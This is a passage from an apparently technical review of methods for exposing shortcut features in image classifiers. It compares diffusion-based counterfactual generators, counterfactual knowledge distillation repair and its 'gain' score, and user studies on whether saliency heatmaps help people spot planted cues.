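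Nearly half of DiME's flips also worked on a second network, but at most 2.1% of them changed the designated feature. Some may have changed the tissue type instead, and others may have exploited a weakness that both networks share.

FastDiME and SCE have nearly the same dominant rate, so these results don't show that SCE is better at finding the hospital. FastDiME may have changed the hospital in more attempts, because it flipped more labels. SCE did better on the second network, where all its flips held, against 60.0% of FastDiME's. But SCE produced no counterfactual for 47% of the images, whereas its flip rate on the synthetic squares was 100%.

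The edits were not very selective either. The oracle measures only two features here, tissue type and hospital, so the sparsity score is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller change to the larger one. SCE scored 58.0%, so the smaller change was on average 42% as large as the larger one. For DiME, which scored 45.9%, it was 54% as large. A typical counterfactual therefore changed both features to some extent. SCE's edits of the synthetic squares were far more selective.

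One likely reason is that staining and tissue structure occupy the same pixels, so a mask can't protect one while the other changes. The diffusion model may also tend to change the two together if it learned from the biased selection of images. Bender and colleagues did not audit a control classifier, which would have shown how much this matters.

Counterfactuals that change both features can still be somewhat useful. Retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 22.0% of the classifier's errors on data without the planted correlation. But a person comparing an original image with such a counterfactual would have to work out whether the change in colour or the change in the cells had flipped the label.

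### What the newer methods test

Two papers from 2026 report diffusion methods that score better than DiME, ACE and FastDiME on many measures. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's gradient at each denoising step to find the pixels that currently matter most, and edits only those. For smiles, it selects the top 5% of pixels and widens the region slightly. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image at one noise level and refines it up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the classifier gives the target label a probability of at least 85%.

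In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues test MaskDiME on faces, street scenes and ImageNet photographs, without planting a shortcut. They measure flip rate, realism, similarity and which attributes change. They acknowledge that counterfactual methods generally lack ground truth, which makes the results hard to validate causally. A classifier with a planted shortcut would have supplied part of that ground truth.

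FiRe comes closer, because Zeng and colleagues include the pacemaker X-rays from the FastDiME study. They call the task shortcut removal, and FiRe achieves a 100% flip rate and the best realism score. But they follow the FastDiME protocol for this task, which uses a classifier that detects pacemakers, and for such a classifier the pacemaker is the causal feature. The result shows that FiRe can erase a pacemaker convincingly. Zeng and colleagues do not measure whether a diagnosis classifier relies on pacemakers, or check whether a search guided by such a classifier would remove the pacemaker.

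Both studies report CD for faces, which is the nearest they come to a test for correlated features. These are the results for smiles on CelebA, together with a stripped-down version of MaskDiME that has no mask and weak guidance:

| Method | FID | Flip rate | MNAC | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.27 | 97.6% | 2.94 | 1.73 |
| FastDiME | 4.18 | 99.0% | 3.12 | 1.91 |
| DiME | 3.17 | 97.2% | 3.72 | 2.30 |
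| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 100.0% | 2.78 | 2.41 |
| MaskDiME, stripped down | 95.76 | 55.2% | 6.15 | 2.43 |
| FiRe | 0.69 | 100.0% | 1.71 | 2.59 |

FiRe has the best FID and MNAC but the worst CD. Zeng and colleagues explain that FiRe keeps the earliest sufficient edit and does not make stronger changes to correlated attributes. That is reasonable if the aim is a small edit, but CD can't show whether FiRe has left out attributes that the classifier uses or ones that it ignores. The stripped-down MaskDiME shows the limits of CD more clearly. It fails on nearly half the faces and produces very unrealistic images, yet its CD is almost the same as that of the full method.

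It is hard to predict how well the two methods would reveal a planted shortcut. Their masks follow the classifier's gradient, so they should be able to find a tag that strongly influences the decision. A hospital's staining would be more difficult because it covers the whole image, and the masks allow changes to only part of it. FiRe also keeps only the largest connected region of influential pixels at each step and stops at the first sufficient edit. If a classifier uses both the mouth and a small tag in the corner, FiRe might flip the label by changing the mouth and leave the tag unchanged.

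## Repairing the classifier as a test of the explanation

If counterfactuals expose a shortcut, retraining the classifier on them with correct labels from a teacher should remove it. For example, in a false counterfactual of a smiling face, only the watermark has faded, and anyone can see that the person is still smiling. Labeled correctly, the image pairs a smile with a faint watermark, a combination that is rare in the original training data. Enough of these images would break the correlation between smiles and the watermark, so the retrained classifier would have to use the mouth.

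The accuracy of the retrained classifier can then serve as a score for the counterfactuals. Less informative edits should improve the classifier less because they add little new to the training set. For example, an edit that closes the mouth and fades the watermark together produces a serious face with a faint watermark, which the training set already has plenty of. If an edit flips the label with invisible noise, the new image is nearly a copy of the original photograph.

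### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Bender and several colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in 2023 and called it Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed it further. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to cues unrelated to the sums.) They call the classifier under repair the student. The procedure works as follows:

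1. For each training image x with label y, make a counterfactual x′ that the student puts in the other class.
2. Show x and x′ to a teacher, who decides whether the causal feature changed.
3. If it did not, add x′ to the training data with the original label y. If it did, discard x′.
4. Retrain the student on the enlarged training set.
5. Make counterfactuals for a separate set of validation images and have the teacher judge those too.
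6. Repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the version of the student that did best in step 5.

According to Delzer and Bender, step 3 discards the true counterfactuals because they mostly show combinations of class and cue that are already common, so adding them would make the imbalance worse.

The teacher can be a person who sees the two images side by side and clicks one of two buttons. For large experiments, Bender, Delzer and colleagues mostly use an oracle trained on data without the planted correlation. If the oracle and the student put x′ in the same class, the oracle discards it, and otherwise it goes into the training set. A third teacher uses a mask M, which is 1 at the pixels of the causal feature and −1 everywhere else. It computes

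Σ |x − x′| · M,

and treats the counterfactual as true if the sum is positive. This rule can fail when the cue is much larger than the causal feature. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels with a square of 8 by 8, brightening the square by 0.5 adds 32 to the sum, but a change of 0.01 across the background subtracts about 40.

The score in step 5 is the feedback accuracy,

feedback accuracy = N(true) / N(total),

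the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher finds that the causal feature changed. Ordinary validation accuracy would be a poor guide here, because the validation images usually contain the same false correlation as the training images. Feedback accuracy has its own weakness. If the generator tends to change the mouth and the watermark together, the teacher will accept most of the edits, and a student that still relies on the watermark will get a high score.

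### Gain

To compare counterfactual methods, Bender and colleagues run CFKD with each of them and measure the student's accuracy on data without the planted correlation. They define

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before.

If the repair raises accuracy from 60% to 84%, the error falls from 40% to 16%. The repair removed 24 of the 40 percentage points of error, so the gain is 60%. A rise from 96% to 98.4% is also a gain of 60%. A negative gain means retraining made the classifier worse.

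They used an oracle as the teacher and obtained these gains, in per cent:

| Method | Copyright tag, ResNet-18 | Copyright tag, ViT-16B | Square | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 37.8 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| DiME | 3.0 | −0.4 | 9.3 | −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 8.3 | 0.2 | −3.3 | 16.3 |
| SCE | 69.6 | 30.9 | 93.4 | 22.0 |

SCE has the highest gain in every column. Its lead is largest on Square, where it was also the only method that regularly changed the background. On Camelyon17, gain reveals a problem with DiME's counterfactuals that the non-adversarial rate misses. Many of the flips held on the second network, but almost none changed the designated feature, and retraining with the counterfactuals slightly harmed the classifier.

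On Square, however, DiME has a gain of 9.3% even though none of its flips changed the background. The gain could be due to chance, since Bender and colleagues report one value per method and no variation between runs, or the extra images may have helped for some other reason.

In their ablation of SCE on Square, gain also followed recovery only loosely. Removing the mechanisms for sparse edits cut the dominant rate by three-quarters, but the gain fell only from 93.4% to 68.7%. Without forced diversity, the gain was 89.9%. So a minority of useful counterfactuals can repair most of the errors, at least on a simple dataset. An auditor who looked at only a few of the pairs might still have missed the background.

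### What extra images do without an explanation

Adding images to a training set can improve a classifier even if the images explain nothing about how it works. Bender, Delzer and colleagues therefore included a baseline that randomly varies the training images with the same diffusion model as the counterfactual method, but without guidance from the classifier.

They tested five classifiers. Three used Square, Camelyon17 and faces with a watermark whose opacity was correlated with smiling. The fourth detected blond hair, with gender as the planted cue. Each of these four used 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96, so about 98% of each class had its usual version of the cue. The fifth used 1,507 microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. Its task was to tell early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are usually also larger, so size was a shortcut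 that nobody had planted.

The scores are average group accuracies, in per cent. Each is the mean of the classifier's accuracies on the four combinations of class and cue.

| Classifier | Square | Watermark | Blond hair | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| With random diffusion images | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| After CFKD with SCE | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

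The random images didn't improve three of the classifiers and improved Square only a little, so extra data alone can't account for most of CFKD's success. They did remove 24% of the watermark classifier's errors, though, compared with 58% for CFKD, perhaps because adding noise and removing it again happens to fade some watermarks.

This baseline changes how to interpret a small positive gain. When Bender, Delzer and colleagues replaced SCE with other methods on the watermark data, average group accuracy was 62.1% with DiME and 60.6% with FastDiME. Both methods count as repairs, with gains of 22% and 19%, but random images did slightly better than either.

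CFKD also improved the student on data without any planted correlation. The researchers infer that the teacher was correcting other shortcuts, which nobody had identified. That is possible, but the oracle had learned from more data than the student and may simply have been a better classifier. Either way, some of the gain on a planted dataset is probably unrelated to the planted cue. Subtracting the gain of a control classifier would give a fairer estimate of how much came from correcting the planted shortcut.

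CFKD worked even when the correlation was perfect, so the training data had no counterexamples. Methods that give more weight to existing counterexamples cannot work in that case. CFKD's success is good evidence that its edits create combinations missing from the data, such as a light square on a dark background.

The researchers also made new counterfactuals after the repair. In their printed examples, the edits to Square now changed the small square instead of the background. On the faces, the expression changed instead of the watermark, and on the follicles, the inner cells changed instead of the size. These are single examples, but they compare the same generator on a biased classifier and a largely repaired one. If the generator had been changing the watermark regardless of the classifier, it should have kept changing it after the repair.

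### Comparing the teachers

Bender, Delzer and colleagues tested how much the teacher matters by repairing a classifier on Square with each kind of teacher, using a weaker correlation of 0.6 and a single round of CFKD. The oracle produced the best student, but the human and mask teachers also clearly improved the classifier. When the teacher accepted or discarded counterfactuals at random, the student's accuracy fell to chance.

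They conclude that the improvement comes from the teacher's knowledge, not from more data. The random teacher is a harsh control because, besides lacking that knowledge, it added a wrongly labeled image whenever it kept a counterfactual in which the square had really changed. The random-teacher experiment shows that wrong labels do harm, but the random diffusion images are a better test of what extra data contributes.

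The human result is encouraging but narrow. The paper describes one teacher, whom it doesn't identify. That teacher only had to see whether a small square had become lighter or darker, which is much easier than judging whether a tissue sample has turned malignant.

### One dataset, three sets of gains

Three studies by overlapping teams have measured gains on Square. In the next table, the gains for Bender, Delzer and colleagues are calculated from the accuracies they report. Bender, Kunz and colleagues give means and standard deviations over four random seeds.

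| Method | Bender and colleagues (June 2025) | Bender, Delzer and colleagues (October 2025) | Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8 ± 38.8% |
| DiME | 9.3% | 0.0% | 69.1 ± 3.5% |
| FastDiME | −3.3% | 75.7% | 66.3 ± 7.4% |
| SCE | 93.4% | 88.8% | 90.6 ± 1.0% |

SCE's gain is stable, but the other methods' gains are not. FastDiME's rose from slightly below zero to about 76% in four months, so the set-up must have changed in a way that strongly affects it. ACE's latest result is consistent with two seeds showing no gain and two showing a gain of about 78%.

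The 2026 results also weaken the case for treating high gain as a sign of informative counterfactuals. DiME and FastDiME rarely made a robust flip in that study, yet each removed about two-thirds of the classifier's errors. Bender, Kunz and colleagues argue that meaningless edits don't raise gain, because a student learns nothing from noise that flips a label. But they used 800 training counterfactuals per student and acknowledge that, on simple datasets, a few reasonable ones might bring a big improvement. Even if they are right about noise, a few meaningful edits may therefore be enough to raise DiME's gain, though someone browsing its output would mostly see bad ones.

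SCE's gain on Camelyon17 was 22.0% in the June study and 22.2% in 2026, when every malignant training sample came from the same hospital. It was 52% in October 2025, when about 2% of each class came from the other hospital. Real counterexamples in the training data probably make the repair easier, which would explain much of the difference.

### Repair with labels from clustered heatmaps

Saliency maps can also guide a repair, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of explanation. The usual technique is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. Delzer and Bender describe it as follows:

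1. Make a heatmap of the classifier's decision for every image.
2. Compute the similarity of each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Keep only each heatmap's nearest neighbours.
3. Treat the similarities as links in a network, and use the network's main eigenvectors to give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, so that similar heatmaps lie close together.
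4. Group the heatmaps into clusters. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which of them show the shortcut.

One demonstration used handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red and all the remaining digits left white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clear clusters, one for zeros that the classifier recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

The clusters show which images contain the cue, which several repair methods need to know. Delzer and Bender tested four of these methods. GroupDRO is familiar from Waterbirds, and DFR retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. P-ClArC finds the direction that represents the cue inside the network and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction.

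These four methods first received the true labels for the cue, while CFKD received none. In the symmetric versions of the datasets, 98% of the images in each class have that class's usual version of the cue. In the asymmetric versions, only one class is skewed this way and the other is evenly split. The table gives average group accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows whether SpRAy produced labels good enough to replace the true ones.

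| Dataset | Before repair | Best of the four methods | CFKD | Usable SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 (RR-ClArC) | 94.5 | Yes |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 (RR-ClArC) | 91.5 | Yes |
| Watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 (RR-ClArC) | 79.6 | No |
| Watermark, asymmetric | 59.4 | 80.5 (RR-ClArC) | 86.6 | Yes |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.5 (RR-ClArC) | 79.1 | No |
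| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 78.6 (RR-ClArC) | 87.2 | No |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 81.3 (RR-ClArC) | 78.7 | No |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 (DFR) | 75.4 | Yes |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 (DFR) | 83.9 | Yes |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, even though the other methods had perfect labels. It failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where average accuracy did not change and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

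SpRAy's labels were unusable for four of the nine datasets. On the other five, the four methods generally did worse with SpRAy's labels than with the true labels. Some usable clusters also took a long search through settings to find, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have found them. They suggest that gender was hard to cluster because it consists of many smaller features, such as beards, make-up and chin shape.

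This supports the idea that counterfactuals are more useful than heatmaps for repair, but the comparison is uneven. CFKD's oracle learned from a version of the data in which every combination of class and cue was equally common. Building that version required knowing the cue for each image, which CFKD is not supposed to need. Delzer and Bender reply that the oracle stands in for an expert who could classify the images by eye. That is reasonable for smiles but less certain for tissue samples. SpRAy also had very little data on the rare combinations, with only eight training images for each in the symmetric datasets.

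Despite its title, the study does not independently confirm CFKD. Both of its authors also worked on the October 2025 study, and the two papers report identical CFKD scores for the four symmetric datasets and the follicles, so the scores probably come from the same runs. The unrepaired follicle classifier's score changed from 65.9% to 72.5%, which lowers CFKD's gain on the follicles from 53% to 41%.

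### DiDAE and the freight cars

CFKD needs thousands of counterfactuals, and SCE is slow because it searches for each one separately. DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders), by Bender, Kunz and colleagues, replaces the search with a single calculation. It made about 48 counterfactuals per second on Square, while SCE took close to a minute for each.

Its frozen network turns an image into a vector z. A dictionary supplies directions v₁, v₂ and so on in the same space, ideally one for each recognisable feature, and the image has a coefficient cₖ along each direction. To change feature k, DiDAE computes

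z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ) · vₖ,

where c′ₖ is the highest or lowest coefficient observed on a set of validation images. Besides z′, the diffusion model receives a code computed from the original image, which preserves details such as pose and layout.

The audited classifier enters through a linear approximation of its output, P(z) = w · z + b, whose sign gives the class. This determines whether to raise or lower the coefficient. The step that would just reach the decision boundary is

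δ = −P(z) / (w · vₖ).

For example, if P(z) = 2 and w · vₖ = −0.5, the coefficient has to rise by 4. The edit should flip the label if the validation images allow a rise of 5, but not if they allow only 3.

To find out which directions a classifier uses, the researchers first fit P with a penalty that limits it to a few directions. They decode every edit that should flip the label into a picture and run the real classifier on it. They count a flip as verified only if the real classifier changes its label and the intended coefficient has moved the right way in the decoded picture. They then rank the directions from most to fewest verified flips.

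They applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs, without planting a shortcut. They used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The top direction, which an automatic tool had named "bin", changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate feature for this task. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that classifiers associate graffiti with freight cars, so finding it again here is a useful check. Bender, Kunz and colleagues present the tracks as a new finding.

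The pictures were needed to interpret the result. They showed that the "tracks" direction represented a central view down a receding line, not rails in general, and that the classifier labelled an empty track "freight car". The usual way of exploring a dictionary, looking up the photographs that activate a direction most strongly, had led only to a general direction for trains.

After one round of CFKD on the tracks direction, average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a 21.6% reduction in error. This improvement is based on very few photographs. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement. The verified flips are much better evidence than this improvement that the classifier uses tracks.

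The test gives a clearer result when the shortcut is planted. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats on photographs chosen so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat". The water jet ranked first, with 92 verified flips. Repair raised accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one, so most of the improvement came where the shortcut had misled the classifier. The verification step was also useful, because a direction named "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted flips, the second most of any direction, but only four were verified.

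The researchers selected the fireboat photographs with the same dictionary direction that the ranking later found, and they acknowledge that this checks the ranking and is not a discovery. The dictionary was certain to contain the cue, as it was on Square, but DiDAE can't find a shortcut that has no direction in the dictionary.

DiDAE also reduces the teacher's work. Each edit belongs to a direction, so a person can label a whole direction at once by looking at a collage of pairs. On Square, this worked as well as an oracle that judged every image, with gains of 80.1% and 79.2%. For blond hair, where the directions mixed several features, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%.

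### Does gain simulate a human study?

Bender and colleagues describe measuring gain as simulating a human study, with an oracle in the role of the user. They add that this avoids a weakness of subjective ratings, since people may prefer explanations that match their expectations, while gain increases only when an explanation helps to correct the classifier. This is an advantage because a counterfactual that closes a mouth looks convincing to anyone who expects a smile classifier to use the mouth, but it does not help repair a classifier that relies on a watermark.

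The oracle is a poor model of a user because it is correct by definition, whereas a user can misread an image, get tired or overlook a faint change. The results with other teachers show how much correct labels matter. Random labels ruined the student on Square, and labelling whole directions reduced the gain for blond hair by about a third.

The teacher and the auditor also answer different questions. The teacher decides whether the smile changed, while the auditor wants to know what the classifier uses instead of the smile. Suppose a human teacher sees two photographs of the same smiling face that look identical, but the classifier labels the second one "not smiling". The teacher can correctly answer that the smile has not changed, and the second photograph goes into the training set with the right label. If that photograph contains a slightly fainter watermark, it may help repair the classifier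 without the teacher noticing the watermark.

The results for ACE suggest that this can happen. Bender and colleagues found its edited images hard to distinguish from the originals, but in the October 2025 study ACE repaired the watermark classifier about as well as SCE did, with average group accuracies of 79.4% and 79.6%. The two studies may have used different settings, so the edits in the October study may have been easier to see. If they were just as hard to see, people would learn far more from SCE's counterfactuals than from ACE's, even though the two methods would have nearly the same gain.

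Labelling DiDAE's directions comes closer to an auditor's task, because the teacher has to recognise what a set of edits has in common and decide whether that feature belongs to the class. But the teacher for the freight cars and fireboats was the study's first author, who knew which cue the team had planted in the fireboat data. Bender, Kunz and colleagues now call gain "coarse and teacher-dependent" and propose a blinded study in which people judge unfiltered counterfactuals from every method. Such a study could ask participants whether the causal feature changed in each pair and what else changed. Researchers could use the answers about the causal feature to retrain the classifier and measure the gain, and the other answers would show whether the participants had found the shortcut.

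## What people find with saliency maps

An audit is useful only if people can tell from its output what the classifier relies on. Counterfactuals are slow to make and need a diffusion model, so to be worth the effort they should help people find planted cues more often than saliency maps do. In several user studies that tested saliency maps on their own, the maps at best made participants somewhat more suspicious of a biased classifier, and in one comparison participants preferred the biased classifier to the fair one.

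### Dog breeds with matching backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave each of ten dog breeds its own background, then trained a ResNet-50 to recognise the breeds. Every beagle in the training set stood in a canyon, every pug on a highway and every Great Pyrenees in snow. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some experience with machine learning.

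The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, and judged whether the classifier was ready to be sold to customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The study used three kinds of heatmap. A gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The mean ratings were:

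| Heatmap | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two kinds of heatmap, participants rated the biased classifier more than 1.5 points lower than the ordinary one, but with integrated gradients they rated it no lower. For every kind, a majority said the heatmap for the biased classifier did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, which suggests that many noticed something was wrong. But some would still have recommended the classifier, and participants as a group did not reject it as firmly as one trained on random labels.

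The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much of the participants' suspicion came from the heatmaps. Participants may have noticed the cue from the photographs alone, since a pug pasted onto a highway looks odd. They rated whether the classifier was fit for sale, and someone who gave it a 2 might not have known that the background was the problem.

A lack of information in the heatmaps doesn't seem to explain the failures. In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds against a blue sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. It scored 97% on pictures of sky and forest with no animals in them, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They then made heatmaps of the network with 15 methods and compared them to an ideal map that puts all the relevance on the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and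 close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.1.

### With and without a warning

An auditor who already suspects a cue has an easier task than one who doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both situations with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals (their term for shortcuts) and told the other nothing. Participants then rated, again from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment.

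Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The study also included two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as a hospital tag, for which someone has collected example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

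| Shown to participants | No warning, ordinary classifier | No warning, planted cue | Warning, ordinary classifier | Warning, planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw only predictions never rated the classifier with the planted cue lower than the ordinary one. SmoothGrad heatmaps lowered the median rating of the classifier with the planted cue by one point, to the middle of the scale, so participants became unsure about it but did not reject it. The warning did not change that median, but medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a moderate effect.

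Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave a median rating below 3. This may be because TCAV scores each concept by name, so a person warned about spurious signals can see whether the classifier responds to one. But somebody has to think of the concept and collect the images before TCAV can score it.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The 2022 study also compared heatmaps by computer for three planted cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The researchers planted them in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, always in a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. They confirmed reliance on the cue with a score,

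spurious score = P(f(x + cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j),

where j is the class that had the cue in training. This is the probability that adding the cue to an image from which it is absent switches the prediction to class j. Classifiers with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue. Those below 0.1 for every cue and class served as controls.

They then used SSIM to make three comparisons. The ranges below cover four kinds of heatmap for the hand X-rays.

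| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses the cue, and an ideal map showing only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Classifier that uses the cue, and a control, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Classifier that uses the cue, and a control, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row represents an auditor who knows the cue and looks at an image that contains it, so higher values are better. The heatmaps locate the tag but not the blur, even with these advantages. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag.

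High values in the last row mean that the heatmaps look similar whether or not the classifier uses the cue, so they could lead to false alarms. The clearest example is the dog photographs with tags, where the gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.71 for the classifier that used the tag and 0.76 for the control. Large empty areas may account for some of this similarity. Still, heat on a tag is weak evidence that the classifier relies on it unless an auditor can compare the heatmap with a control classifier's.

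The middle row represents an auditor who doesn't know the cue and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, but these numbers are inconclusive. For three of the four kinds of heatmap, the similarity was below 0.4, which the researchers describe as weak, so the biased classifier's heatmaps did look different from the control's. The difference might come from the shortcut or just from training a second network, and comparing heatmaps from two control classifiers would help to tell which. In any case, a real auditor usually has no control to compare with.

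The middle row also tests a hard case of not knowing the cue. If a hospital stamps many of its X-rays, an auditor who picks images at random will see some tags and may notice heat on them without having suspected them first. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the auditor must also request the heatmap for the class that the tag predicts. An auditor who looks at an X-ray without a tag, or at the heatmap for another class, could easily miss the cue.

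*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable to explanation methods. It argues that some may be effective at detecting spurious correlations that the auditor doesn't know about, and it proposes a score for comparing them in that situation. However, a comparison of three kinds of heatmap suggests that a good score does not guarantee that people will notice the cue.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, showed heatmaps for an ordinary ImageNet classifier to 166 people, most of them graduates in information technology. Each person saw one kind of heatmap and estimated how accurate the classifier was on 12 classes. Guided backpropagation, which tends to highlight edges, scored best on four of seven mathematical measures of quality. Yet people who used it misjudged the accuracy by about 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with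 18.1 for Grad-CAM and 21.3 for LIME, a method that finds important regions by hiding parts of the image. Guided backpropagation also had the highest similarity for the hospital tag, at 0.81, but that number may overstate its value to an auditor. Kares and colleagues planted no cue and had no group without heatmaps, so their study compares kinds of heatmap but can't show whether any of them helps.

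### Face-recognition models biased by pose

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested a bias involving skin tone and face angle rather than a mark or a background. They trained a fair face-recognition model on a balanced set of synthetic faces and two biased models on skewed sets, one where light-skinned faces appeared only from the front and one where dark-skinned faces did. Forty participants each completed 32 trials comparing heatmaps from these models, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

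When participants compared the fair model with the one whose training images showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing (p = 0.36). When they compared it with the model whose training images showed light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence was not consistently related to which model was fair.

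The second result suggests that heatmaps can mislead people. It is probably less certain than its p-value implies, because a binomial test treats every choice as independent and each participant made several. The 58% preference is also small. Even so, if people were good at spotting the bias, 40 participants making many choices should have shown it, and they did not.

The researchers correlated pose with skin colour and not with the label, so this bias is not quite a planted shortcut. The result is most relevant to cues like gender or staining, which have no specific location in the image.

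### A heatmap that contains the answer

When people fail with a heatmap, the heatmap may describe the classifier poorly, or they may have misread a good one. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) separated these causes in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* by including an "oracle explanation", an artificial heatmap they designed to give away the answer.

The study's 42 participants, all with some machine-learning experience, did two tasks with networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. In the first, model selection, one network was trained on correctly labelled photographs and the other on photographs of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as buses or trains. Participants studied 32 example images with both networks' predictions, then answered 15 questions, mostly about which network was more likely to be right on a new image.

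The second task, called counterfactual simulation, used only the correctly trained network. Participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change its label. The blur was placed at random and often left the label unchanged, so these images are not counterfactuals in the sense used for audits.

For model selection, the oracle explanation followed simple rules. If a network detected a bus or train, the map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular region if there was none. If it detected neither, the map highlighted some other object. When both networks gave the same answer, the more confident one got the brighter map. A participant who worked out these rules could have answered every question about individual images correctly. For the blurring task, the map highlighted a vehicle when the network detected a bus or train. Otherwise it showed random patches, to suggest that no blur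 would change a negative prediction.

One group saw no heatmaps. The others saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or the oracle explanation, either only with the examples or with the test questions as well. Their accuracy was:

| Heatmap | Shown with | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
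| Oracle explanation | Examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle explanation | Examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons per task. The closest was the drop to 48.9% with SmoothGrad (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083). With only about six people per group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. An improvement from 67.8% to 80.0% would matter in practice if it held up in a larger sample.

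The groups were small, but the oracle result indicates that a more faithful heatmap would not by itself solve the problem. People who were shown the answer still got about a quarter of the model-selection questions wrong. They had to infer the rules from 32 examples, and their interpretations varied widely. Explaining the rules beforehand might have helped a lot.

Participants also described the networks in their own words. In the model-selection task, 41.7% of those with the oracle explanation mentioned that one network mistook cars or other vehicles for buses and trains, compared with 16.7% of those without heatmaps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The oracle explanation may have helped people notice this flaw, even if it did not clearly improve their answers about individual images.

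In the blurring task, the heatmaps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern. Without heatmaps, 83.3% of participants noticed that negative predictions stayed the same after blurring, compared with 12.5% of those shown SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM heatmaps. One participant with Grad-CAM thought the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

The flaw in this study was a set of wrong labels, and Im and colleagues say they did not test spurious correlations. Their results are therefore better evidence about how people read heatmaps than about how often people find shortcuts.

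### Why people miss the cue

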